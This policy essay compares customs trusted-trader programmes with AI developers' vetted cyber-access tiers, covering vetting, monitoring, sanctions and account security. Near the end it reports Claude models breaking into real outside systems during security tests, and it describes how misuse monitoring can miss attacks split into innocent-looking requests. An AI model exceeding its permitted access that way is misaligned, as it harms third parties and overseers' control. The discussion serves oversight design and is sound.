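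Some people outside the top tiers can still benefit from them. Through its Codex for Open Source programme, OpenAI offers selected maintainers of critical projects credits and conditional access to Codex Security. This tool looks for flaws, tests them in an isolated environment and proposes repairs for a person to review. It suits maintainers who want working patches and don't need exploits. But OpenAI selects the projects, and it may overlook critical ones that aren't well known. OpenAI also works with security vendors such as Cisco and Snyk, whose customers may get better protection without applying for anything. A small firm can get better filters this way, but it can't use them to test software it wrote.

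### The risk of one more member

The best argument for keeping a tier small is that every new user might be malicious, careless or vulnerable to theft. The risk each one adds depends on what the tier unlocks and how well the developer can vet that kind of person.

In the earlier example, about 1 in 2,250 members was malicious. Suppose vetting lets through twice as many malicious people among independent researchers, because they have no employer to confirm their story. About 1 in 1,100 admitted researchers would then be malicious, and each honest one would need to provide about $8,000 of benefit instead of $4,000. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in widely used software before criminals do could easily be worth that much.

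Suppose a bank gives access to 50 employees, each as trustworthy as a member who passed the better vetting. The chance that at least one of them is malicious is about 2%, or 25 times the risk from the lone researcher. The bank is still the safer choice per user, because it can supervise its staff and the access supports 50 people's work. But a developer that counts organisations may greatly underestimate how many people it has let in, since 40 organisations with 50 users each add up to 2,000 people.

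The argument for a small circle gets stronger as models improve. If the capability made a malicious member 100 times as harmful, rather than 10 times, the harm it added per malicious member would rise from 9 units to 99. Each honest researcher would then have to be worth 11 times as much, or about $88,000, and many would not be, at least not every year.

The value of an extra defender depends on who already has access. If a dozen members are testing the same web browser with the same model, a thirteenth will mostly find flaws that the others have already found. But someone who maintains the control software for a few hundred rural water pumps may be the only person looking for flaws in it. If she is refused access, the next person to look may be an attacker. A developer that can admit only a few more people to its strongest tier should therefore favour applicants whose software no current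 member examines, and those who can repair the flaws they find. Choosing applicants by prominence does nearly the opposite, because famous software already has the most people testing it.

The case for limiting access to a small group is weak for milder permissions. When a tier adds little to what a malicious person could already do, excluding individuals prevents little harm and still makes honest ones lose time.

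### What to ask of a researcher and of a bank

Proportionate requirements would hold both applicants to the same standard but accept different evidence, and ask for more from the applicant with more users and systems. OpenAI already does something like this for account security. Since June, it has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on its Advanced Account Security setting. An organisation can instead attest that its company login resists phishing. That is convenient for a bank, but OpenAI then relies on the bank's word, even though the bank has more accounts that could be stolen.

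The table suggests what each might provide for a tier that unlocks working exploits.

| What the developer needs to know | Lone researcher | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An accepted document, or a live interview and two referees the developer already knows | Proof that the bank made the application, and a current list of named users |
| Past conduct | A few published flaw reports, with proof of control over the account that published them | How the bank screens, supervises and removes security staff |
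| Permission | The owner's public testing policy, or written consent | A list of its own systems, and separate consent for suppliers' systems |
| Account security | A physical security key | A company login that the developer has tested |
| Somebody who could notice misuse | The software's maintainer, who confirms the project and receives the findings | A second employee who approves each test |
| When to check again | Each year, and before a stronger model | The same, and whenever contractors gain access |

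An experienced researcher could probably assemble the file in a day, because most of it already exists. The bank's file has to account for many more people and might take several weeks, but that is a small burden for an institution with its own compliance department.

If the simpler route for individuals is also easier to cheat, malicious applicants who could have posed as a company will pose as researchers instead. The developer should therefore ask for evidence that is easy for an honest person to provide but hard for an impostor to obtain. A real researcher can readily show a five-year history of flaw reports that manufacturers accepted, while a criminal would have to spend years building one or steal somebody else's. A long questionnaire is a poor test because it takes an honest volunteer a weekend, while a criminal with a language model can fill it in within minutes.

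Newcomers have no track record, however good they are. They could start with provisional access and build a record, or work on a project whose maintainer is willing to take responsibility for them.

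## How members are monitored, suspended and removed

A newcomer can earn trust by building a record only if the certifier keeps that record and acts on it. In its January 2026 audit, GAO examined whether CBP did both for CTPAT in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

### 480 members and 35 investigations

CBP's log linked 480 CTPAT members, about 4% of the total, to roughly 2,200 security incidents. In a typical incident, officers find something illegal in a member's supply chain, such as marijuana in a truck on the Canadian border or counterfeit goods on a ship. Just under half of the incidents involved drugs. Members' incidents made up about 1% of all recorded cargo incidents, but that share means little unless we know how much cargo members moved and how often officers opened it.

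Two-thirds of the 480 members had a single incident. The other 160 averaged about a dozen each, so at least three-quarters of the incidents involved a member that had already had one.

CBP's guidance required a post-incident analysis for every incident, in which staff would investigate, decide how far each member was to blame, and choose a sanction. Staff completed 35 analyses, fewer than 2% of the number required. Officials told GAO that the guidance was out of date and that staff did an analysis only when the programme's leaders asked for one.

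CBP can reasonably skip some incidents, because a full inquiry into every small trademark seizure would waste time. But it often kept no record of why it had dropped a case. In a random sample of five members with incidents, GAO found eight incidents that staff had decided, without explanation, not to investigate. Investigating every incident may also have been feasible. The 2,200 incidents over five years come to about three a year for each of the programme's 157 employees, on top of the nearly 18 validations each would need to do.

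A fair guess is that CBP suspended or removed fewer than a third of the 480 members, but the records are unreliable. GAO reports that 166 were suspended or removed, or 35%. However, 166 is also the number of enforcement records the auditors tested, so the figure may count records rather than members, and in 30 instances the same suspension seemed to appear more than once. If each of those instances was one surplus record, 136 actions remain, which would cover at most 28% of the 480. The auditors also found seven actions with a record missing, and 99 of the 166 records had at least one blank field. They judged the data too unreliable for the analysis they had planned.

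CBP suspended or removed a member about once for every 15 incidents. Many incidents are not the member's fault, so the right rate is well below one per incident. But CBP's rate is low enough to resemble the case in Harrington's model where a regulator demotes one in ten of the firms it catches and the threat of demotion loses most of its deterrent effect.

### The air carrier

One of the five sampled members, an air carrier, was involved in a seizure of prescription medicine in September 2021. CBP staff recorded that they would not analyse the incident, gave no reason, and did not change the carrier's status.

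| Period | Carrier's status | Further incidents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to October 2023 | Member | 37 |
| October 2023 to April 2024 | Suspended | 3 |
| April to September 2024 | Reinstated | 76 |

One of the 76 happened on the day CBP reinstated the carrier. GAO found no further action against the carrier in the rest of that fiscal year.

The carrier went from about 1.5 incidents a month before its suspension to about 14 a month after it. Part of that increase comes from a change in what CBP records. Around fiscal 2024, CBP began to log small trademark violations and seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and recorded incidents involving air carriers in CTPAT rose from 99 to 428 in a year. The wider count could explain a fourfold rise, but this carrier's rate rose about ninefold. The three incidents during the suspension are poor evidence that suspending the carrier improved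 its security, because CBP gives only a rough date for the change and the wider count may not have begun until near the end of that period.

The audit also doesn't report how much freight the carrier handled. An airline that flies millions of parcels for strangers will carry some contraband however careful it is, so 76 seizures might be a good result or a terrible one. CBP needed to find out whether the carrier was careless, in which case it should have lost its benefits, or just handling a lot of freight, in which case CBP should have recorded that and spent its time on someone else.

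### Why CBP lost track

Headquarters staff typed the results of their daily search of seizure records into a spreadsheet. About 39% of the entries had no description of what officers had seized. In 323 entries for Newark, staff did not specify whether they meant the airport or the seaport, gave the wrong state or misspelled the place. They made a separate entry for every member connected with an incident, so one seizure could look like several.

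The spreadsheet also left out incidents that field offices discovered or that members reported themselves. Those were recorded as free text in a different system, the CTPAT Portal. The programme's acting director believed that members seldom reported incidents, but nobody could give GAO a number. The Portal also held suspension records but could not export them, so staff had to extract the data from its back end when GAO asked. A supervisor who wanted to compare members' incidents with their punishments would have had to match the records by hand.

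CBP had no written criteria for choosing a sanction, so better software would not have settled what to do with the air carrier. Officials decided case by case and preferred to work with a member on its weaknesses before punishing it. This is often sensible, because a firm that finds drugs in its own truck, reports them and dismisses the driver is probably safer afterwards than before. But without a written limit, officials can keep putting off a sanction, even through 37 more incidents.

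CBP officials told GAO that they had not projected the staff time needed to handle incidents, partly because they did not expect members to be involved in any. They also had not known that the law required an annual plan matching the programme's resources to its whole workload.

CBP also did not use what it learned from incidents to keep its entry standards up to date. The law calls for a review of the minimum security criteria every year, but officials said that their 2020 revision was the first since 2001. This seems to conflict with GAO's 2008 audit, which found that CBP had by then written new criteria for most types of member. Even counting from 2008, the criteria went 12 years without revision. CBP said it had reviewed some of them since 2020 but could not produce documents showing this.

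### Six recommendations closed in four months

The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, accepted all six of the audit's recommendations, and by May 2026 GAO had closed them all as implemented. CBP wrote a five-year plan, its first for the programme since 2004, and a work plan for fiscal 2027 that sets aside staff for incidents. It now intends to record all incidents in the Portal, including those from field offices and members, and to check a random sample each quarter. It also wrote criteria for immediate suspension, partial suspension and removal, along with a "Vetting Threshold" table that matches types of incident to sanctions. Officials can still adjust the sanction for aggravating and mitigating facts.

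The table is the most useful of these changes, because an auditor can now compare what CBP did with what the table prescribes. But the auditors closed the recommendations after seeing documents, and it is too early for results. CBP has satisfied auditors of CTPAT before. In 2017 GAO found that the Portal was wrongly altering members' certification dates and that CBP's figures on members' benefits were unreliable, and by March 2019 CBP had satisfied GAO on both recommendations. In June 2024, about two months after the air carrier returned to the programme, CBP reported in *Accountability and transparency features in the United States' Customs Trade Partnership* (2024) that it had closed all GAO's recommendations and that 98% of members complied with the security criteria.

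### Suspension from the member's side

CBP could also act abruptly. On 17 May 2024, a month after it reinstated the air carrier, it told Seko, a customs brokerage in Illinois, that it was suspended from CTPAT for 90 days. Three days later, CBP also suspended Seko from a pilot scheme for low-value parcels. In its letters, CBP said that Seko's customs entries did not match the cargo manifests. Seko replied that its compliance rate was above 99.999% and that CBP had given it seven days to respond without identifying any violation, according to International Trade Today's *Seko Logistics to Continue Lawsuit, Says CBP Still Hasn't Provided Reasons* (2024).

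*Seko Customs Brokerage, Inc. v. United States* (Kelly, 2024), a ruling of the US Court of International Trade, describes what happened next. CBP reinstated Seko conditionally from 31 May and gave it 30 days to produce a plan for fixing the problems. Seko sued on 1 June. CBP did not give it a detailed account of the alleged violations, which included illicit goods, poor descriptions of merchandise and defective signatures, until 11 June. Seko therefore could not identify the faults it had to fix for the first 11 of its 30 days, although CBP later extended the deadline to 31 July. The judge refused Seko an injunction because by then it had received most of what it had asked for, and its evidence of lasting harm was speculative. She did not decide whether the violations were real, and no court did later because Seko dropped the case in September, as Trade Law Daily reported in *Seko Drops Suit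 Challenging Temporary Suspension From Type 86 Program* (2024).

In *CTA Renews Call for Due Process on C-TPAT Suspensions*, the Canadian Trucking Alliance complained that a carrier was suspended for nine days and learned of it from its customers. The U.S. Code requires CBP to develop "appropriate protections" for members before it revokes benefits, but these may not limit action to protect national security.

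Suspension can be a mild penalty for a large member. CBP suspended two of the biggest American railways, BNSF and Union Pacific, for 90 days from 22 August 2023, according to Trains' *Customs agency suspends BNSF and Union Pacific from anti-terrorism partnership*. Union Pacific told its customers in *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Notification* (2023) that it expected no delays. It had an incentive to reassure them, but if it was right, losing the benefits did it little harm beyond embarrassment. A small haulier whose customers insist on certified carriers could lose its business in the same 90 days.

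CBP has the parts of a workable procedure. CT Strategies' *CTPAT Suspensions*, a guide from a consultancy that employs former CTPAT directors, says a member that fails to submit its security profile gets repeated reminders and then a final warning of 7 to 14 days. After a security breach, CBP may stop some benefits during its review while the member still appears as certified. A suspension letter gives the reasons and the terms for reinstatement. According to Stagl, writing about the railways, a suspended member has 90 days to respond. If the member doesn't respond adequately in that time, CBP removes it, and it must wait a year to reapply. *US Customs outlines C-TPAT enforcement and appeal rules* says a member returning after an incident must agree to a corrective plan with dates and to unannounced visits.

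### How OpenAI and Anthropic watch members

An AI developer can check requests as they arrive, but it can review past requests only if it has kept them. Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. In September it told one new member, in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that the approval covered only the uses described in the application and was subject to ongoing monitoring. Anthropic still blocks some requests whatever the member's purpose, including requests for help with ransomware or with the servers that criminals use to control hacked machines. OpenAI likewise said in May that it paired its permissive cyber model with misuse monitoring and limits on approved uses. Members of Daybreak have to switch on their extra permissions, which should make the log easier to read because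 requests made with those permissions can be separated from the member's other activity.

Monitoring is weaker where a customer has zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep the customer's requests or the model's answers. Banks and hospitals often want this. In April Anthropic did not accept organisations with zero retention into its programme. It now admits them with zero retention for internal work if they already hold an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI treats zero retention as separate from Daybreak approval, but a project that uses it with GPT-6 Cyber must first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. The name suggests an automatic check that leaves no stored copy, but OpenAI's access rules don't describe how it works.

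Software can still check a request before deleting it. But without a record of earlier requests, it can't detect an attack that somebody has split into 50 innocent-looking requests over a month, and the developer can't find out after an attack what the member obtained.

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The clause sets no notice period or scale of penalties. Using the access to serve customers without approval is an explicit ground for removal. An organisation may have up to 75 users in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. If it exceeds the limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there automatically lose access until it is back within the limit. Unlike Seko, a member facing this penalty can see it coming and knows how to end it.

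Anthropic lets applicants it has turned down try again after seven days. That wait is fair to somebody who sent the wrong certificate, but would be far too short for somebody removed for misuse. Members of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes can also be blocked from work they have permission to do. OpenAI tells its members to contact support with the exact message and the request's identifier, which at least gives a reviewer something specific to examine.

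OpenAI's access rules contain no figures on suspensions or removals, and Anthropic's rules describe the grounds for removal but not how often it happens. Applicants therefore can't use these rules to judge whether either company enforces its terms. A tier with no removals could have excellent members or poor monitoring. Outsiders could discover how bad CBP's figures were because Congress had ordered an audit.

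### Whether members deserve closer watching

Unlike CBP, an AI developer doesn't reward members with lighter checks, so it can watch them more closely than other users. In the earlier example, members were a little over a fifth as likely as applicants to be malicious, but ten times as harmful if they were. The average member therefore carries about 2.2 times the expected harm of an unvetted applicant with default access. If Press's square-root rule is applied to expected harm, a developer should review the average member about 1.5 times as often as that applicant. If the capability multiplies harm by 100 instead of ten, it should review the member nearly five times as often.

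Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a critical essay about Anthropic's programme, compares the programme to the rules that make banks learn what is normal for each customer and look harder at the risky ones. Helton questions whether the aim is safety or protection from lawsuits. Both aims would require much the same monitoring, though a company worried mainly about lawsuits might prefer not to publish what it finds.

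Monitoring is difficult because honest members' routine work looks like crime. Suppose each of the 8,982 honest members runs 20 sessions a month and the software wrongly flags 1% of those sessions, producing about 1,800 false alarms. If each of the 4 malicious members misuses half of their 20 sessions and the software detects 30% of that misuse, it raises 12 true alarms. A reviewer would have to open about 150 flagged sessions, on average, to find one real case.

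Counting flags by account works much better. Only about nine honest members would collect three or more flags in a month, along with two or three of the four malicious ones. A reviewer who starts with those accounts would find that about one in five is malicious, compared with about one in 3,300 accounts with a single flag.

These figures overstate how well the software works because they assume that false alarms fall at random. In practice, most would fall on penetration testers, whose authorised work is the most aggressive, so a tester with three flags may just have had a busy month. A developer should compare such members with others doing the same job and check their requests against the systems they have permission to test. A request aimed at an unknown company's address needs much more attention than the same request aimed at a registered test server.

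Closer monitoring may also drive honest people away. A researcher who dislikes it can use a less restrictive developer's model, or run one on her own machine, where nobody sees her requests. This risk is a reason to tell members in advance what the developer records and who can read it. It only weakly supports leaving the strongest tier unmonitored, because anyone who could do the same work elsewhere has little need of that tier.

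### Whose secrets are in the log

Security teams have better grounds than most users for objecting to logs. A hospital that asks a model to test its patient-record system may reveal passwords, network plans and an unrepaired flaw. A consultant may have promised clients to keep such details confidential. The logs of thousands of members would together list unrepaired flaws in important systems, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service would value that list more than almost anything a single member holds. A developer that also sells security products could learn from the logs what its competitors are working on.

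Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check identity documents. Anthropic says Persona holds the documents and photographs, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Users have criticised how Persona retains data and its links to the investor Peter Thiel, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*. Keeping identity records apart from request logs is still sensible, because a thief would then need both to connect a named person with an unrepaired flaw.

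A developer can answer much of the objection by limiting who reads the log. Software can scan everything, while employees open a session only after the software flags something. Employees would record why they opened it, and would tell the member afterwards unless doing so would compromise an investigation. The developer could delete the text after perhaps 90 days and keep a count of flags for longer. Ninety days is enough time to notice most campaigns of misuse, but an attack discovered a year later would be hard to trace.

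Letting members store their own logs, as Anthropic plans, protects confidentiality better but could let a dishonest administrator delete the evidence. The developer could detect tampering without reading the logs by keeping a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from its contents that stops matching if anybody changes the file. If a member can't produce an intact log after a flag, the developer should suspend the member's access until it can.

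### A sanction rule for an AI tier

Both the air carrier and Seko would have been better off under a rule that set the consequences of a violation in advance. The table gives such a rule for a tier with access to working exploits. The time limits are judgements, but they are close to those customs agencies already use.

| Trigger | First step | Time limits | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lapse in account security, or an unlisted user | Written warning | 7 days to fix it, then the tier switches off | Access returns when the developer confirms the fix |
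| Requests outside the approved uses, with no sign of an attack | The developer blocks that kind of request | Member answers within 5 working days; decision 5 working days later | Proof of permission, or a corrected list of uses |
| A stolen account, signs of an unauthorised attack, or three unexplained flags in a month | The developer suspends the user, or the whole organisation if it can't tell who was responsible | Written reasons within 24 hours; decision within 14 days | Cause found, repair checked, 90 days of closer review |
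| Deliberate misuse, or false information in the application | Removal | Appeal within 30 days; decision within 30 days | New application after a year at the earliest |

Another customs programme, for firms that claim refunds of duty, offers a precedent for starting with a warning for small lapses. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a certified firm that breaks the programme's rules gets a written notice instead of a fine, unless there is fraud or repetition. A firm that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose its certification until it has corrected the problem.

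The developer should be able to impose an interim suspension before it is certain of misuse. Suppose an honest member's access is worth $50,000 a year and a malicious member's does $9 million more damage a year than default access would. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above about 0.6%. The chance is about one in five for an account with three flags, but far below 0.6% for an account with one ordinary flag. A single session that plainly shows an attack in progress should be enough for suspension. Access is worth much more than $50,000 a year to a hospital in the middle of a break-in, so the developer should decide its case within hours and leave it the milder tier in the meantime.

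Written reasons should include the account, the dates, the requests and the term that the member seems to have broken, because a member cannot answer a reason as vague as "inconsistent activity". Any deadline for a corrective plan should start only when the member has these details. The developer may withhold how its software detected the requests, since disclosing that would help the next attacker.

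Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. CTPAT allows 180 days to decide an appeal, which is too long for a consultant who depends on the tool. Customs rules are faster for the private operators of centralized examination stations, where officers inspect cargo. An operator has 10 days to appeal and normally gets a written decision, with reasons, within 30 working days, according to the eCFR. If an AI developer misses its own deadline, a member accused only of straying outside its approved uses should get its access back. A member suspected of an attack should stay suspended while the case goes to a senior manager, because the delay doesn't reduce the risk the member poses.

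Members also need a reason to report their own incidents. CT Strategies says that CBP looks favourably on a member that does so but may still punish it. An AI developer could go further and promise that if an organisation reports a stolen account or a rogue employee within a day and hands over its logs, only that user will lose access. An organisation that hides such an incident should lose its access to the tier.

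Suppose a consultancy with 40 approved users has a tester who runs an exploit against a company that isn't a client. The software flags it on Monday morning, and the developer suspends the user within the hour. By Tuesday morning the consultancy has the time, the target and the text of the request. It finds that the tester mistyped an address, warns the affected company, and agrees to restrict the tool to addresses its clients have confirmed. The developer tests that restriction, restores the user on Friday, and reviews the account closely for 90 days. If the same thing happens again during that period, the developer suspends the user the same day and must write down why the first fix failed before anyone regains access.

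## Trust extended to brokers, contractors and foreign partners

When CBP certifies an importer, it opens fewer of that importer's containers. The suppliers, packers and truckers who handled the goods benefit too, although CBP may never have checked them. An AI developer has the same problem when it approves a company whose staff, contractors and clients it doesn't know.

### How customs status spreads

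According to GAO, CTPAT accepts foreign manufacturers only from Canada and Mexico, so the Ohio importer's furniture factory in Vietnam can't apply itself. Its furniture still gets the importer's lower risk score. CBP may visit the factory during a validation, but otherwise relies on the importer, which must have a written process for screening its business partners and monitoring them afterwards.

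Firms that handle other people's goods can spread the benefits of certified status to firms that lack it. A consolidator combines goods from several shippers, so one container can hold cargo from both a certified firm and one that nobody has vetted. A certified haulier that is short of trucks may hire a subcontractor whose drivers it barely knows. A customs broker files declarations and payments for importers, usually without seeing the goods. A firm's foreign branch may share its name but not its managers or practices. And a criminal who puts a certified firm's name on shipping papers may get that firm's treatment without ever having dealt with it.

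### Why brokers head the list

Of the 480 CTPAT members that CBP linked to security incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 153 were customs brokers, more than any other type of member.

| Type of member | Members linked to incidents | Incidents | Incidents per linked member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs brokers | 153 | 331 | 2.2 |
| Truckers, Canadian border | 71 | 240 | 3.4 |
| Truckers, Mexican border | 58 | 66 | 1.1 |
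| Importers | 49 | 61 | 1.2 |
| Sea carriers | 34 | 654 | 19.2 |
| Air carriers | 31 | 888 | 28.6 |
| Rail carriers | 22 | 208 | 9.5 |

These figures don't show that brokers are dishonest. CBP officials told GAO that staff may log every member connected with a shipment before they work out who was to blame. The auditors found four entries with the same date, place, drug and amount, each naming a different member. For example, if officers find heroin in a sofa, the log could list the importer, the trucker and the broker, even if only a warehouse worker knew.

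Brokers seem to appear in the incident log more often than importers, relative to their numbers. They make up at most about a third of CTPAT's members, so at least 4% of them had an incident, compared with about 1.5% of importers. But a busy broker may file for hundreds of importers, any of which could be a bad one. Air and sea carriers are the extreme case, with 65 firms in the log even though they make up less than 1% of members, or fewer than 110 firms. That doesn't mean most certified airlines and shipping lines are smugglers, because they carry huge amounts of cargo for strangers.

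A fairer measure for a broker would be the number of incidents per 10,000 declarations, along with the number of clients involved in those incidents. Twenty incidents spread over 20 clients may only reflect the size of the business, but 20 from two clients the broker took on last year would justify a visit.

Where the records give a location, most of CBP's suspensions and removals followed incidents at the southwest border, although truckers on the Mexican border account for under 3% of the incidents in the log. One possible reason is that a trucking firm's own driver usually has the trailer for the whole trip, so the firm is easier to blame than an airline that accepted a sealed parcel. The records have so many gaps that this is only a guess.

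### Drugs, people and unpaid tax

GAO gives several examples of smuggling through certified firms. In one, a railway carried two people into the country illegally across the southwest border. In another, an air carrier brought khat, a controlled stimulant, into a large airport. GAO doesn't name the firms or say whether they knew. A railway can easily carry a stowaway without help from its staff. Smuggling under a stolen company identity is plausible, but none of these examples involves it, so the risk is hard to quantify.

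The best recent evidence on evaded taxes comes from Europe, but it concerns simplified import procedures, which traders can use without AEO status. It doesn't show that certified firms commit the fraud. It does show what happens when one authority relaxes its checks because it relies on what someone else is supposed to do later.

Importers normally owe value added tax (VAT) when goods enter the EU. Under a procedure called CP42, a firm that brings phones into Belgium for a buyer in Germany pays no VAT in Belgium, because the tax is due in Germany. If the phones stay in Belgium, or the German buyer sells them and disappears, nobody pays. Belgian customs has already released the goods, and the German tax office may not know they exist. A second procedure, the import one-stop shop, exempts online purchases from VAT at the border because the seller is supposed to collect it at the time of sale.

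The European Court of Auditors examined both procedures in a report published in March 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*, goods imported under them were worth about €260 billion between 2021 and 2023. The European Commission could not estimate how much tax was lost, but the auditors found significant losses in the imports they sampled. They also found no assurance that goods imported under CP42 moved on to another country, and several cases in which importers had understated the value of phones, clothes, shoes or jewellery. Traders who broke VAT rules could keep importing, and penalties differed widely between countries.

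The auditors wanted customs to collect evidence of onward transport when the goods arrive. The Commission accepted the recommendations, but some only partly because they would need new laws. Asking for evidence at the border is the right idea, since that is the last moment when customs holds the goods. For an AI developer, the equivalent moment is just before the model answers.

### Mutual recognition and the weakest certifier

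Under mutual recognition, a customs agency deliberately extends trust to traders that another agency has vetted. *Economic benefits of MRAs for authorised economic operators* (Williams and Maralani, 2019) quotes the World Customs Organization's definition, under which an agency that accepts another's validation findings also agrees to give members of the other's programme substantial and comparable benefits. Australia, China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and the United States, for example, all recognise exporters certified under New Zealand's Secure Export Scheme, so a firm that New Zealand has vetted once can get easier treatment in all six.

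These agreements take little work to run because the partners trust each other's standards and don't have to make them identical. Williams and Maralani count it as an advantage that nobody repeats the vetting further along the supply chain, and for an honest exporter it is. But if New Zealand certifies the wrong firm, six other agencies will also scrutinize it less and have less reason to look for the mistake.

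Suppose ten certifiers recognise one another's approvals. Nine of them admit 5% of malicious applicants and the tenth admits 50%. If malicious applicants chose a certifier at random, about 10% would get in. If they all knew which certifier was weak and applied there, 50% would get in however strict the other nine were, and all ten would have to accept them.

Raising the tenth certifier to the standard of the others would only partly solve the problem. If all ten admitted 5% of the applicants they should refuse, and made their mistakes independently, such an applicant who tried each of them in turn would have a 40% chance of getting in somewhere. Certifiers that recognise one another therefore need to share refusals as well as approvals.

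Customs agencies have some protection against smugglers who shop around for a certifier. A certifier usually wants to see a real business in its own territory, and setting up ten of those is expensive. The agency at the port of arrival can also still open any container. Agencies are supposed to check that their laws and procedures are compatible before they sign a mutual recognition agreement, but compatible rules can still produce different decisions, as they do in Bulgaria and the Netherlands under the same EU customs law.

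### Staff, contractors and clients in AI tiers

An AI developer that approves a bank has to decide which people at the bank that approval covers. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay edition of its application form for organisations, tie access to particular accounts, software keys and user IDs. A customer may give access only to its own personnel who need it, and is responsible for everything that happens under those credentials. It can't share or sell the credentials, or the capabilities they unlock, without written consent, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use. Contractors working under a government's approval can use the access for that government's mission but not for their own commercial work.

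Under Anthropic's rules, an outside firm that tests a company's systems should apply for access itself. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers, a company can add only people from the team it named in its application. Approval also doesn't carry over to the company's other Claude accounts, which is stricter than customs often is with foreign branches. The Defense tier is much looser, with no default limit on users. On Anthropic's smaller team plans, every user gets access to this tier automatically, so an accountant could have it without requesting it.

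Customers are the harder case. OpenAI bans members from reselling access or building it into products for customers, so in June it told them to keep a separate organisation or workspace for internal security work. By November it allowed a company to use one organisation for both internal work and customer products if it switched on the extra permissions only for internal projects. This is more convenient, but a single wrong setting could now give the company's customers the restricted behaviour.

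Security firms can serve clients in two ways under OpenAI's partner programme. They can build approved capabilities into a product that shows customers only selected output, or have trained staff operate the model and hand over the result. OpenAI says that in both cases access to the underlying model stays with the partner.

Anthropic set similar limits in October, when it accepted applications only for services in which the applicant's own staff use the model and the client receives a finished product, such as a report or a patch. By December it also accepted applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It still had no application process for products that let customers write their own requests.

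A consultancy in one of these programmes is much like a customs broker, because it acts for clients whom the certifier has never met. A criminal who can't get into a tier could hire an honest consultancy to "test" a company that he falsely claims to own. The consultancy would break in for him and send him a report. Denying the client access to the model doesn't prevent this, because he only needs the report. The consultancy has to confirm who owns the system before it starts.

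Cloud companies are another intermediary, because many customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic requires by default. The verification programme is therefore open on Bedrock only to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platforms themselves. This clause is ordinary in a software contract, but after a misuse it could leave the member, the cloud company and the developer blaming one another.

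### Stolen and shared accounts

Passwords and one-time codes sent by text message are weak defences for a tier like this, because an attacker can copy the login page and trick a member into typing them there. With phishing-resistant sign-in, the member's device or security key responds only to the genuine site's address, so the attacker gets nothing usable from the fake page.

OpenAI has required this for its most permissive models since June. Its November rules also require every individual applicant to have a physical security key, and existing members had until 1 October to get one or lose their access. Members can no longer sign in to these accounts with a password, an emailed code or a text message. Anyone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently, which is harsh but prevents attackers from getting in by persuading a support desk to reset it.

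Software often signs in with an API key, a string of text that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic limits the damage a copied key can do by making members replace their keys every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting keys in the Defense tier. Organisations in the two higher tiers must also attest that they use company-controlled devices and run background checks on staff. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI checks that requests come from an approved network address.

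These measures work much better against thieves than against members who want to share. If a tester lends a colleague his key and PIN, the colleague will pass every check. The developer's best chance of noticing is to check the log for signs of sharing, such as an account that is active 20 hours a day or switches between two quite different kinds of work.

### What happened with Mythos

Within about two weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview in April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group had been using the model without permission since the first day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in. The group reportedly still had access when the story came out but had not used the model for cyberattacks.

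Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, as eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* also reported. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's systems or affected Anthropic's core systems. The claims about the group's size, its motives and how long it had access rest on Bloomberg's reporting, not on Anthropic's statement.

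David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports his point. If one user in 2,250 is malicious, as in the earlier example, a group of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of including at least one. But this leak reportedly came through a company working for Anthropic, not through a member, so stricter vetting of members would not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he gave was how easily this leak happened.

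Contractors can cause harm even when nobody steals access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, all built by the same external partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests, so the partner had close to the most permissive access possible, outside any tier.

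Anthropic could search its past transcripts for incidents, whereas a customs agency can't search last year's containers again. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The company found the fourth while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, and then searched about 481 million more widely chosen transcripts without finding anything else as serious. The incident missed by the first search shows that keeping a log doesn't guarantee finding what is in it.

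### Whether developers should accept one another's vetting

A small security firm that has already sent its documents to OpenAI would save time if Anthropic accepted the result of OpenAI's review, but neither company's access rules provide for accepting the other's reviews. Anthropic does rely on other bodies' judgements to a limited extent. A penetration-testing firm can support its application for the Red Team tier with an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of an association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws.

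The firm needs only one of these items, so the easiest one to get is the effective requirement. An accreditation can take months of preparation, whereas somebody might earn a credit by finding one minor flaw. Anthropic also verifies the business and asks about its security controls, so a credit alone isn't enough to gain access, but it is weaker evidence than the other items that the firm is what it claims to be.

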